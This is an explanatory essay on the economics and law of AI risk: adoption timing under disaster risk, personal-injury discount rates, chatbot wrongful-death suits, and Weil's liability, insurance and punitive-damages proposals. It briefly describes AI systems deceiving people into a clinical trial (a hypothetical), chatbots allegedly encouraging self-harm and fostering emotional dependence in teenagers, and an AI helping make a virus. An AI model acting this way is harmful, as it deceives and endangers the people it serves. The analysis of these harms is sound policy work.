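| Extra output now | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Old output lost through lock-in | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Net damage from the new technology | 60 | 120 |
| Adopt when belief in disaster is below | 4.3% | 2.6% |

At 3% growth, the total loss is 93.3, and multiplying it by λ and k gives 4.67. The industry should therefore adopt when 0.2 exceeds 4.67μ, that is, when μ is below 4.3%. An extra percentage point of growth doubles the net damage and lowers the threshold for μ to 2.6%.

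A higher discount rate raises the thresholds. With ρ at 7%, they would be 8% and 6.7%. A lower chance of being locked in also raises them. If that chance were one in ten instead of one in two, the threshold at 3% growth would rise to about 21%. Making a system easier to withdraw can therefore justify adopting it much earlier.

### Why faster growth can slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a technology that promises more growth should spread more slowly. First, damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a locked-in industry suffers more each year. Second, faster growth places a larger share of the total benefits in the distant future, and the benefits lost to a short delay are small by comparison.

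The thresholds in the table are calculated with quality fixed, but the new technology keeps improving during the wait, which increases the output an industry gives up by waiting. If the believed probability of disaster starts at 20%, applying the rule each year leads to adoption after about 12 years at 3% growth and 13.6 years at 4%. Faster growth still delays adoption, but by much less than the gap between the two thresholds might suggest.

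In their own example, Acemoglu and Lensman assumed a discount rate of 4%, growth of 2% for the old technology, and equal quality at the start. They put the initial probability of disaster at 20%, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also included lesser harms. A disaster would arrive after 20 years on average and lock in half of the industries using the technology. Damage would range from one to five times output. On these assumptions, all industries should have adopted the new technology after about 40 years if it grows at 2.6%, and after almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

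Those dates are for the most dangerous industries. Under the same rule, the least dangerous industries adopt after about 9 years at the faster rate and 18 years at the slower rate. For them, damage only cancels out the new technology's output, so faster improvement mainly increases what they stand to gain. Acemoglu and Lensman show that when damage is smaller than output, faster growth always speeds up adoption.

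The delay of almost 60 years depends heavily on the discount rate, ρ. With ρ at 4% and growth at 3.8%, the gap is only 0.2 percentage points, so each unit of permanent damage is multiplied by about 500. If ρ were 5% and everything else stayed the same, full adoption would take about 32 years, compared with about 36 at the slower growth rate, so faster growth would no longer delay it. The result is a reason for caution about growing, permanent damage when growth is close to the discount rate, but it does not show that more productive AI should generally spread more slowly.

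Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for regulation is less sensitive to these numbers. Companies adopt too early if other people bear part of the damage. In the table's example, a company that bears only half of the damage will adopt once it puts the probability of disaster below 12%, although society should wait until the probability is 4.3% or less. The first companies to adopt may also be in the wrong industries. For example, a social media platform can profit from disinformation that does great harm to democracy. Taxes set for each industry could correct this, but governments may lack the information to set them. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also propose letting low-risk industries choose whether to adopt, while barring high-risk ones from using the technology until a fixed date.

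### Learning only through use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Arrow and Fisher had made a similar assumption about land. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called it "independent learning". The assumption may suit a canyon, because biologists can study it while it is still wild. Safety testing before launch is the closest equivalent for AI.

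The economist Joshua Gans questioned whether AI's harms would become known this way. His 2024 paper, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, distinguished "lab learning" from learning by doing. In his model of learning by doing, the chance of discovering a harm rises with the share of the economy that uses the system, and is zero if nobody uses it.

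Suppose the developer in the earlier example can release the system to a share of users in the first year and to everyone in the second. If use is the only source of information, releasing to two-thirds of users gives a two-thirds chance of discovering the bad outcome in time, and that outcome then does only two-thirds of its damage. The table shows the best first step in each case and its expected value in billions of dollars.

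| How the developer learns | Release is irreversible | Release is reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release reveal the outcome | Wait: 40 | Release to everyone: 50 |
| Use reveals the outcome | Release to two-thirds: 23.3 | Release to everyone: 50 |
| Nothing reveals the outcome in time | Release to everyone: 20 | Release to everyone: 20 |

If the release is irreversible and the developer can learn the outcome only through use, waiting is worth no more than $10 billion. The best plan is a large but incomplete release, whose value is 6.7 + 40 − 23.3, or $23.3 billion. The subtracted 23.3 is the expected damage, which accounts for the chance that the developer discovers the problem while a third of users are still unexposed. If the developer can reverse the release, it should release to everyone at once, because it learns the most from wide use and mistakes do little damage.

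Gans's case is strongest when a planner is somewhat pessimistic. If the probability of the bad outcome rises from 20% to 32%, an immediate release to everyone loses $4 billion on average. If the developer couldn't learn from a partial release, it should never release the system. But a release to 60% of users is worth about $3.5 billion, because the developer may learn that the system is safe enough for everyone. A developer who would otherwise reject the system can therefore have good reason to adopt it early. If the probability of the bad outcome is much higher than 32%, the expected losses from a partial release exceed the value of what the developer would learn.

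Lab learning works best when a product behaves much the same in the laboratory as in the world. Gans gives drugs and building materials as examples. Lab learning works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change behaviour once millions of people use it. A short trial can also make a useful system look bad. AI may discourage students at first by making their work harder to assess, then help them once schools find ways to use it for individual teaching.

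Gans also proposes ways to make learning more useful. Governments can prepare to limit the damage from AI, for example by strengthening cybersecurity or keeping an archive with secure time stamps so that nobody can pass off a fabricated historical record as genuine. This reduces the need to discover harms through early use. Governments can also fund several kinds of AI design. If everyone relies on one design and it proves harmful, regulators may have no practical alternative to switch to. Gans compares this with nuclear power, where military requirements led to reactor choices that might not have been the safest or most efficient.

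Acemoglu and Lensman thought people could gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They accepted that early adoption might speed up learning, but noted that it might also increase the risk. They left experiments in a few industries for future work.

### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

The most useful evidence would be the share of serious harms that tests find before release. In the example, waiting beats a release to everyone if tests catch more than one-third of harmful systems, but it beats the best partial release only if they catch more than 44%. Regulators could estimate the share by checking, after each serious incident, whether earlier tests had found the fault. They would also have to count faults that developers fixed before anyone was harmed, or they would underestimate the share. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that developers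 can find at least some problems before a public release, but one case is little evidence of how many they miss.

Investigators could assess how reversible AI adoption is from records of companies withdrawing harmful systems. They could measure how long companies take to remove a system after discovering a problem, and how much of the damage remains. A hospital that has dismissed the staff who used to do the work may take months to return to its old way of working, even if the software is easy to remove.

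Learning through use also requires early, limited damage that warns of worse to come. If the bad outcome does the full $150 billion of damage however few people have the system, and before anyone can react, even a small release carries the whole risk, and people learn of the danger too late. A model that could help one user make a dangerous pathogen might be like this. The evidence may well favour Gans for a classroom tutor, since a school can start with a few classes and watch the results. But if a system could do catastrophic harm in the hands of its first few users, any useful learning has to happen before release, and waiting is worthwhile only if the tests can find the danger.

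## Court awards for lifelong injury

Testing will miss some faults in AI systems, and some of the people injured by those faults will need care for life. Courts already value such injuries after car crashes and mishandled births. The judge has to convert the cost of decades of future care and lost earnings into a single payment, usually made soon after the case ends.

In England and Wales, a court award should put injured claimants in the position they would have been in without the injury, as far as money can. As Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, Mahmood (2024) described the aim in her statement *Personal Injury Discount Rate* as full compensation, "no more, and no less".

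### From yearly costs to one payment

The judge first works out the yearly loss at today's prices, for example £100,000 for carers, and then estimates how long it will last, using life expectancy for care and the likely retirement age for earnings. Because the claimant gets the money early and can invest it, the judge discounts each year's loss by the return the claimant can expect to earn safely. To do this, the judge multiplies the yearly loss, which lawyers call the multiplicand, by a multiplier that combines the duration with the discount rate and, according to i-law, also allows for inflation.

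Suppose care costs £100,000 at the end of each year for 50 years, and the discount rate is 0.5%. The first year's care has a present value of about £99,500, and the last year's about £77,900. All 50 amounts add up to £4.41 million, so the multiplier is 44.1. If the claimant's investments grow 0.5% a year faster than the cost of care, the money runs out exactly when the 50 years end. (In practice, judges use tables that also allow for the chance of dying earlier.)

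The figure for the fiftieth year is lower only because of investment returns. Pure time preference (ρ) plays no part in the calculation, so the lower figure does not mean that pain in 50 years matters less than pain now. When the English rate was −0.75%, a claimant needed about £146,000 today for care that would cost £100,000 in 50 years. This was because safe investments were losing value against inflation, not because later suffering matters more. The rate can therefore differ from the social discount rate that a government uses to appraise a railway.

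### The rate in England and Wales

The modern method comes from *Wells v Wells*, decided in 1998 by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. The claimants included a 24-year-old steelworker with a brain injury and a child with cerebral palsy caused by negligent obstetric care. According to Casemine, the Court of Appeal had reduced their awards by using a discount rate of 4.5%, based on returns from shares. The Lords instead based the rate on index-linked government bonds, whose payments rise with inflation. They set it at 3%, according to the judgment in *Warren v Northern General Hospital Trust* on BAILII.

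Law Gazette reports that the Lords refused to treat injured claimants as ordinary prudent investors, because claimants may have to sell shares after a crash to pay their carers, while ordinary investors can wait for prices to recover.

Since 2001, the Lord Chancellor has set the rate. The table shows how much a claimant who needs £100,000 a year for 50 years would receive at each rate.

| In force from | Discount rate | Lump sum |
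|---|---|---|
| July 1998 (*Wells v Wells*) | 3% | £2.57 million |
| June 2001 | 2.5% | £2.84 million |
| March 2017 | −0.75% | £6.09 million |
| August 2019 | −0.25% | £5.33 million |
| January 2025 | 0.5% | £4.41 million |

Small differences in the discount rate matter a great deal to young claimants. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *Damages (Personal Injury) Order 2001*, a critic argued for 2% instead of 2.5%. He calculated that the higher rate would cost a 25-year-old woman losing £40,000 a year about £150,000.

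The 2.5% rate then stayed in place for almost 16 years, while the return on index-linked bonds fell below zero. The rate was corrected in a single step in March 2017. A claimant with the needs in the table would have received £2.84 million just before the change and £6.09 million just after.

Insurers, who pay many of these awards, objected to the new rate, and Parliament changed the method in 2018. The law now assumes that claimants take a little investment risk, though less than a prudent investor ordinarily would, and the Lord Chancellor must review the rate at least every five years. A court can still use a different rate if persuaded to, according to the Ministry of Justice's *PIDR Equalities Statement*.

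For the 2024 review, an expert panel modelled claimants who would need their money for 20, 40 or 60 years. It assumed their costs, including carers' wages, would rise one percentage point a year faster than consumer prices. A discount rate of 0.5% therefore corresponds to investment returns of about 1.5% above inflation, after tax and charges.

The panel recommended a rate between 0.5% and 1%. Mahmood rejected 0.75% because the 20-year claimant would have had only a 47% chance of full compensation. At 0.5%, each of the three types of claimant had at least a 55% chance of full compensation and at most a 25% chance of a significant shortfall. But two of the three also had at least a 40% chance of ending up with 120% or more of what they needed. She accepted this because she thought avoiding serious shortfalls was more important.

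A one-in-four chance of a serious shortfall is still high for someone who cannot work to make up the difference. If the claimant's investments in the earlier example grow 0.25% a year more slowly than the cost of care, instead of 0.5% faster, the £4.41 million runs out after about 42 years. *Lord Chancellor announces discount rate*, a response from APIL, an association of claimants' lawyers, reports that a third of people with life-changing injuries could not meet their care costs even at the previous rate of −0.25%. APIL has an interest in higher awards, and its figure is not directly comparable with the panel's 25% because it covers any shortfall, not only a serious one.

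Negative discount rates also undermined the method courts used to calculate housing awards. A disabled claimant may need a larger house, but if the defendant pays the whole extra price, the claimant's heirs eventually inherit a windfall. Courts used to multiply the extra price by the discount rate to get a yearly cost, which made the award zero or less when the rate turned negative. In *Swift v Carpenter* (2020), a woman who had lost part of her leg argued that this was not fair compensation.

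An injured claimant needed a house costing £900,000 more than her old one. The Court of Appeal estimated what an investor would pay today for the right to receive that £900,000 of the house's value when she died, which was expected to be in about 45 years. Discounting at 5% a year gave about £98,000, so the court awarded her the remaining £802,000. The judges used 5% for the house, although the rate for future care was negative, because the two rates apply to different investments.

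### How American courts do it

American courts have no single official discount rate. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jones & Laughlin Steel Corp. v. Pfeifer* (1983). Howard Pfeifer, who loaded coal barges in Pennsylvania, slipped in 1978 on ice that his employer had failed to clear. He earned $26,025 a year and was 12½ years from retirement.

The trial judge multiplied the two figures to get $325,312.50. He subtracted $66,352 that Pfeifer could have earned from light work and about $33,000 that his employer had already paid him, then added $50,000 for pain and suffering. The judge neither added future inflation nor discounted the total, because Pennsylvania's courts presumed that inflation and interest rates would cancel out.

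The Supreme Court set the award aside and told the trial judge to choose a discount rate deliberately, based on the safest available investment. If a judge includes forecast inflation in future wages, the discount rate should be the market interest rate after tax. If inflation is left out, the rate should be lower, and the justices would accept any rate from 1% to 3% that the judge explained. Without any wage increases, Pfeifer's $325,000 of lost wages would have a present value of about $304,000 at 1% and $268,000 at 3%.

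Some courts had mixed the two methods by leaving inflation out of the wages and then discounting at a market rate that included it. Suppose inflation is 6% and the market rate is 8%. A year's wages of $26,025, due in ten years and rising with prices, have a present value of about $21,600. The mixed method gives only $12,100.

Alaska went further than Pennsylvania. Its supreme court ruled in *Beaulieu v. Elliott* (1967) that judges should not discount lost wages, because inflation and rising real wages would together offset the interest earned on the award. In 1976, the court let claimants add predictable raises for length of service. The legislature later required discounting unless both sides agree to use the old rule.

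This approach, called total offset, gives the same result as a discount rate of zero. Advocate's *Increasing value by reducing to present value* calculates that a loss of $50,000 a year for 40 years is worth $2 million under total offset and about $1.37 million at a net rate of 2%. The opinion in Pfeifer's case, which FindLaw reproduces, cites an economist who argued in 1976 that productivity growth roughly matches the real interest rate over the long run. The justices thought he might be right but lacked the evidence to require everyone to use total offset.

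Under total offset, nobody has to pay experts to argue about forecasts. It would also have come close to the official English rates since 2017, which have all been within a percentage point of zero.

### Payments for as long as the claimant lives

Even with the right discount rate, a lump sum will usually be too large or too small, because nobody knows how long a claimant will live. The claimant who receives £4.41 million for 50 years of care might live for 60, and would have needed £5.17 million. If she dies after 20 years, about £2.8 million (at the care prices of that year) remains for her heirs.

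Periodical payments avoid this problem. The defendant or its insurer pays for care every year until the claimant dies, so the payer bears the cost of an unexpectedly long life. The court needs no discount rate for this part of the award. Since 2005, English courts have been able to order such payments without the parties' consent. They can also link the payments to carers' wages, so that the payer bears the risk of rising care costs.

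Periodic payments work only if the payer will still exist in 50 years, and an English judge must be satisfied that the payments are reasonably secure. The National Health Service meets this test easily. A young AI company would probably have to buy the payments from an insurer, which would charge for the risk that the injured person lives a long time and that wages rise.

Claimants also cannot spend future periodical payments early. American courts have traditionally awarded lump sums, although some states allow periodical payments and the two sides can agree to them in a settlement.

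### Pain, lost enjoyment and death

Pain, unlike a carer's work, has no market price. English judges follow published ranges for each type of injury, which reach roughly £500,000 for the most severe. The award covers both pain and lost enjoyment of life, and judges compensate for lost enjoyment even if the claimant is permanently unconscious. American juries have more freedom in setting the amount. The justices in Pfeifer's case warned that a "highly impressionistic" award for pain could outweigh the careful calculation of lost earnings.

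These sums are set by convention. Judges do not usually estimate the pain of each future year and discount it, so an award does not show how much weight they give to later suffering.

A defendant can owe far less for causing a death than for causing a disability. Suppose a faulty medical AI system kills one 15-year-old in England and leaves another with brain damage that requires £100,000 of care a year for 50 years. The injured child can claim £4.41 million for care, plus lost earnings and a sum for pain. The dead child's parents can claim funeral costs and a bereavement award, which ministers set at £15,120 in 2020, and the estate can claim for any suffering before death. If nobody depended on the child for money, there is little else to claim.

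The gap arises because compensation pays for the needs of living people. Someone who has died no longer needs carers, so courts compensate the survivors for what they have lost. A lower award for a death does not mean that the court considers death the lesser harm.

American awards for a child's death can be much larger, because many states let juries compensate parents for the loss of their child's company. But these awards measure something different from the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million value of a statistical life, because survivors' claims leave out most of what the victim lost.

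A developer that considered only expected damages could therefore spend too little on preventing deaths. Suppose a safety measure costs £1 million and prevents one child's death in England. The damages the developer would avoid are less than the measure's cost, but a regulator using a value close to the American one would find the measure well worth its cost. Punitive damages, which American courts can add for especially bad conduct, narrow the gap in some cases.

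### Suits over chatbots and children

American families are now asking courts to apply these rules to chatbots. The mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself, sued Character.AI and Google in 2024, alleging that a chatbot had encouraged him. The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges* reports that both companies settled in January 2026, so no jury put a value on his death.

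Most of the suits against OpenAI are in California. In the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a San Francisco judge grouped 12 of them in February and paused them until a judge could take charge of the group. They include suits by the parents of Adam Raine and Amaurie Lacey, two teenagers who died by suicide. The plaintiffs who requested the grouping allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to make users emotionally dependent, tested it too little and failed to warn them.

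Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted 13 more complaints over two days in October, eight of them from state attorneys general. The states' main claim is that OpenAI described unsafe products as safe, especially to parents. Such suits usually seek penalties and changes in conduct rather than compensation for a particular family.

One of the private suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents allege that ChatGPT drew him towards harmful ideas about death over three months. They say he asked it directly about suicide 23 days before he died, and that OpenAI alerted nobody. They want damages and restrictions on children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party has verified that it is safe.

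The Raines similarly seek both money and changes to the product. They claim damages for their own loss and for their son's suffering before he died, as well as punitive damages, and they want OpenAI to check users' ages. None of these families can state an amount in their complaint, because California bars plaintiffs from doing so in suits over injury or death. A child of 15 or 16 rarely supports anyone financially, so any compensation to the parents would mostly be for losing his companionship, which a jury has to value without a formula.

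Other suits follow a February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, whose victims included several children aged 12 and 13. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in June 2025 OpenAI closed an account it linked to the shooter, but did not tell the police because it judged that the conversations showed no imminent and credible risk. On 3 December, a federal judge refused to keep most of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT secret.

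According to Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, courts have rejected the argument that chatbots fall under Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. That removes one defence, but KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible was still an open question on 1 December. None of the families' suits is known to have led to an award of damages.

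### What compensation depends on

A court needs to know who the victim is, and the Habib case concerns a named boy and his parents. This method is harder to apply to the proposed class action over children's data, another of the October suits, because it could cover a great many children whose individual losses are small and hard to measure.

The claimant also has to show that the defendant caused the injury. Chat logs help because they record what the system told the user and when, but they do not show why someone died. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denied responsibility in the Raine case and blamed the boy's misuse of ChatGPT. The Tumbler Ridge families face a further difficulty because another person carried out the killings. If they argue that OpenAI should have warned the police, they will have to persuade a court that a warning would probably have prevented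 the attack.

An award compensates the claimant only if the defendant or its insurer can pay it. A large AI company can afford one award of £4.41 million, but a thousand such awards would total £4.41 billion. Periodical payments spread the cost over decades, which helps only if the payer survives that long.

Finally, money must be able to repair at least part of the loss. It can buy a paralysed claimant carers, equipment and a suitable house. After a death, it can replace income for the survivors but cannot help the person who died. These conditions often hold for a single injury, but an AI disaster could meet none of them.

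## Liability for AI disasters that no one could compensate

Suppose an AI system helps a terrorist group make a virus that kills a million people. Each condition that lets a court compensate a single injury could then fail.

The dead cannot claim compensation, and English bereavement awards for the deaths of 1,000 children would total only about £15 million. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes letting courts award damages for the loss of life itself, which would raise that total. Such damages would still not compensate people not yet born, who cannot sue, and after extinction there would be no courts to award them.

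Delay weakens the threat of a lawsuit even when the victims survive. A company that expects to earn 10% a year on its investments will treat a $1 billion judgment 30 years from now as a cost of about $57 million today. The company may also have closed by then.

Several parties may have contributed to the harm. For example, one company trains a model, another adapts it, a third builds it into a product, and a criminal misuses the product. Under joint and several liability, victims can collect the whole sum from any one of the liable parties, which must then recover the others' shares from them. This helps when one party is bankrupt or abroad. But as Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) notes, adding more defendants would increase the most that victims could collect less than tenfold.

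Some causes of harm are too indirect for any court to impose liability. In an example from Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Meta publishes a model and Chinese developers learn from it. OpenAI then hurries to stay ahead and releases a system that causes harm. Meta's decision contributed to the harm, but Weil does not think a court could hold Meta liable.

Losses can also be too small for each victim to sue over. A data leak, for example, might cost 50 million users $10 each. Class actions can combine such claims, but many companies' terms of service require customers to use private arbitration instead.

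### Why companies ignore losses they cannot pay

A company that could cause more harm than it can pay for is judgment-proof, and the threat of damages does not fully deter it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will take no more care than if the harm were $30,000, because $30,000 is the most they can lose. Similarly, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

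Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, whereas under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care.

Suppose an AI release has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, extra testing would halve that chance at a cost of $1.5 billion, and a court would treat the testing as reasonable care. The testing is worthwhile because it would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion.

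| Developer's assets | Expected saving from testing under strict liability | Expected saving from testing under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |
| $200 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| $400 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion |

A developer that considers only its own money will test if testing reduces its expected liability by more than $1.5 billion. With assets of $200 billion, it tests under negligence but not under strict liability, because testing removes all its liability only under negligence. Under strict liability, it would still be liable for a disaster that happened despite testing, which has a 0.5% chance.

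Negligence also has weaknesses. The court has to know which tests a careful developer would have run. A developer that runs them owes nothing for any harm its system still causes, so it may release a system that society would be better off without.

Insurance doesn't automatically solve the problem. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses they would never have had to bear. Shavell showed that people in this position may reasonably refuse to insure. In his model, a company that cares only about its average profit never buys cover if its assets are smaller than the possible harm.

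Governments can make insurance compulsory. Shavell found that this leads companies to take the right amount of care if insurers can observe that care and set premiums accordingly. If insurers cannot, compulsory insurance may reduce care, because a fully insured company does not pay for the harm it causes. An insurer can check that a power station has installed a safety device more easily than it can judge how well the operators are trained. Similarly, it could confirm that an AI developer ran a test, but would find it harder to tell whether the developer had looked seriously for bad results.

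*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) also discusses a different drawback of requiring companies to own enough to pay for any harm they could cause. The rule can exclude companies that could easily pay for the average harm they cause. For example, a chemical plant might have a small chance of causing several million dollars of damage but an expected loss of only $100,000 a year. An owner willing to pay that much each year should probably be allowed to operate, even without millions in assets.

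### Compensation that nobody pays

Cost-benefit analysis usually treats a project as worthwhile if its benefits exceed its costs, even if they fall on different people. The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks defended this approach in 1939, arguing that a policy is efficient if the people who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off. Nobody has to pay the compensation. The defence of discounting that relies on investing money for later victims also depends on a payment that people could make but may never make.

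Hypothetical compensation for an ordinary loss is at least a payment that could be made. If a new system costs an accountant $50,000 in lost earnings and saves her former clients $80,000, they could pay her $50,000 and keep $30,000. If the system kills her, no later payment can restore her to her earlier position, and if it causes human extinction, no one who gained from it survives to pay.

Paying people in advance for bearing the risk is more plausible than compensating them after a disaster. At the American value of a statistical life, compensating one person for a 1 in 10,000 chance of death would cost $1,420, and compensating 8 billion people would cost about $11.4 trillion. Poorer people would probably accept less, although people often demand more to accept a risk than they would pay to remove it. The larger difficulty is that developers cannot pay people who do not yet exist or ask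 for their consent. Adding up the gains from a release can still be useful, but the total cannot show that the winners could compensate everyone else.

### Charging for the risk of a catastrophe

Weil proposes combining strict liability, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages in smaller cases so that developers pay for a catastrophe before it happens. He was still presenting these three measures in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

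American law already applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of a neighbour who uses dynamite and one who keeps a tiger, both of whom must pay for injuries even if they were careful. He wants courts or legislatures to treat advanced AI the same way, so victims would not have to prove which precaution a developer should have taken.

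He also wants developers to carry more insurance for systems with more dangerous abilities. A developer could release a system only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors provided enough money to do so. This would help if the company's managers underestimated the danger.

Neither measure makes a developer pay for a disaster whose damages exceed all the available money. Weil would address this with punitive damages in "near-miss" cases, in which a system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more.

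In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial and deceives people into taking part. The drug injures 100 of them, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury decides that releasing the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that catastrophe was $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation.

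The example leaves out the probability of the incident itself. If the trial were certain to go wrong, the developer would expect to pay the full $2 billion. If the chance were 1 in 100, it would expect to pay $20 million, which is 1% of the risk it created.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives a general formula for one victim's punitive damages, S:

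S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate. CP is the victim's own compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected before release. In the clinical trial, a 1 in 100 chance of $10 million in injuries makes CT $100,000. CP is $100,000 too, so each victim would receive the full $2 billion and the developer would pay $200 billion in total. Weil suggests that courts could estimate CT from the harm a system actually caused. That would work if the harm was likely from the start, but for an unlikely incident like the one in the trial, it would cut each victim's award to $20 million.

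The last term of the formula measures how closely the victim's injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. EA is the average of EP across all the compensable harms. A victim of a deceptive system might therefore receive much more in punitive damages than a victim of an ordinary software fault.

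A system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $100 trillion loss has an expected loss of $10 billion. For the developer to expect to pay that much, the damages for a compensable incident must equal $10 billion divided by the probability of such an incident.

| Chance of a compensable incident | Damages needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $20 billion |
| 1 in 10 | $100 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $1 trillion |
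| 1 in 1,000 | $10 trillion |

If near misses are common, a developer may be able to afford the damages. If the chance of a near miss is 1 in 100, the damages come to $1 trillion, and the judgment-proof problem returns. A developer with assets of $200 billion would expect to pay only $2 billion, a fifth of the cost of the risk. Compulsory insurance helps only as far as the insurer can pay. California bars insurers from covering punitive damages, so its legislature would have to change that rule before the two parts of Weil's proposal, punitive damages and compulsory insurance, could work together there.

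If the catastrophe would come long after release, the jury also needs a discount rate. Suppose the $100 trillion loss would occur 50 years later and the chance of a compensable incident is 1 in 100. Discounting at 3% reduces the damages from $1 trillion to about $228 billion, and at 7% to about $34 billion. If the loss consists of lives and the jury uses only Stern's pure time preference of 0.1%, the damages are about $951 billion.

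To value extinction, the jury would also have to decide whose lives count. In Weil's example, a release carries a 1 in a million chance of extinction, so the developer should pay a millionth of the value of humanity's survival. Valuing 8 billion lives at the American figure of $14.2 million each would make this about $114 billion. It would be much higher on an impersonal view, which also counts the loss of future generations.

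### Objections to Weil's proposal

Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, which few victims of AI could prove. Weil thinks state courts have the power to drop this requirement, but considers legislation more likely. A legislature would find it harder to remove the constitutional limit on the size of awards. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. In the clinical trial example, the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil notes that some precedents support high multiples, but his method would often require them.

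A jury might also be unable to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil replies that every safety policy depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of seeing how the system failed. He suggests that specialists test whether a model could carry out a given kind of attack and how likely it would be to do so. But he says the jury should use only the risk that a reasonable developer would have estimated before release. The failure can therefore help experts decide what to examine, but it should not raise the jury's estimate of the risk, so the jury loses much of the advantage Weil describes.

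Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence to strict liability because developers do not receive all the benefits of their systems. Suppose a freely published model enables cyberattacks that cause $1 billion in damage but helps defenders prevent $3 billion in damage from other attacks. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the damage and earn nothing from the prevention, so it might not publish the model. To address this, Weil would subsidise the useful work separately. That is a sound answer when a government can identify the benefits and is willing to pay for them, but defenders using free software may leave little record of the attacks they prevented.

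Victims might also lose from strict liability. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that it could greatly increase the cost of insuring people against injury. If the rule made AI systems only slightly safer, the people it was meant to protect would be worse off.

The most serious limitation is that a dangerous system might cause no smaller incidents first. Weil accepts that his method works poorly in that case. The method could also encourage a developer to prevent embarrassing near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe. The last term in his formula is meant to discourage this, because precautions that leave the catastrophic risk unchanged do not reduce N. But if a developer eliminates near misses, it will never face a lawsuit in which a court could apply the formula.

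### Nuclear power and oil spills

Governments have dealt before with possible losses larger than a company's assets. When the United States opened nuclear power to private companies, most electricity companies would not build plants without affordable insurance, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that the act made insurance compulsory, placed liability on particular parties and provided government support for losses beyond what the insurance covered.

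At first, private insurers covered only $50 million to $65 million per nuclear plant, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). Congress later added a pool. If the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, now $500 million, the owners of all American reactors must contribute. The insurance and the pool together provide about $16 billion. The company isn't liable for damage beyond that amount, and Congress would have to decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

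Victims of a reactor accident know whom to claim from and, in a serious accident, do not have to prove fault. Every owner may have to pay for an accident at another plant, so each has a reason to care about safety at the other plants. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that insurers have priced each site carefully and made a profit, although policy limits protect them from the worst losses.

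A cap still leaves the judgment-proof problem in place, since a company has no financial reason to prevent damage above the cap. Removing the cap does not give the company the money to pay for that damage. Japan placed no limit on the liability of the company that owned the Fukushima plant, but after the 2011 disaster the company could not pay on its own, and the government had to finance much of the compensation.

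*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the closest parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines. Weil opposes using the Price-Anderson Act as a model for AI. He argues that AI developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes because nobody knows how to make an AI system safe at any level of ability, whereas regulators know how to make reactors safe. He thinks the act makes sense mainly as a way of compensating people. His view seems right about the act's cap on liability, but compulsory insurance and a shared pool could be useful without a cap.

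*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that AI developers form a mutual insurer, a non-profit company that they would own together. The insurer could also sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. The rest of the industry would cover any liability that the responsible company still could not pay. Five developers contributing $20 billion each would provide $100 billion, which would cover many serious accidents but only 0.1% of a $100 trillion loss. The contract would also need to define an AI incident, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* points out that insurers and developers could easily disagree about the definition.

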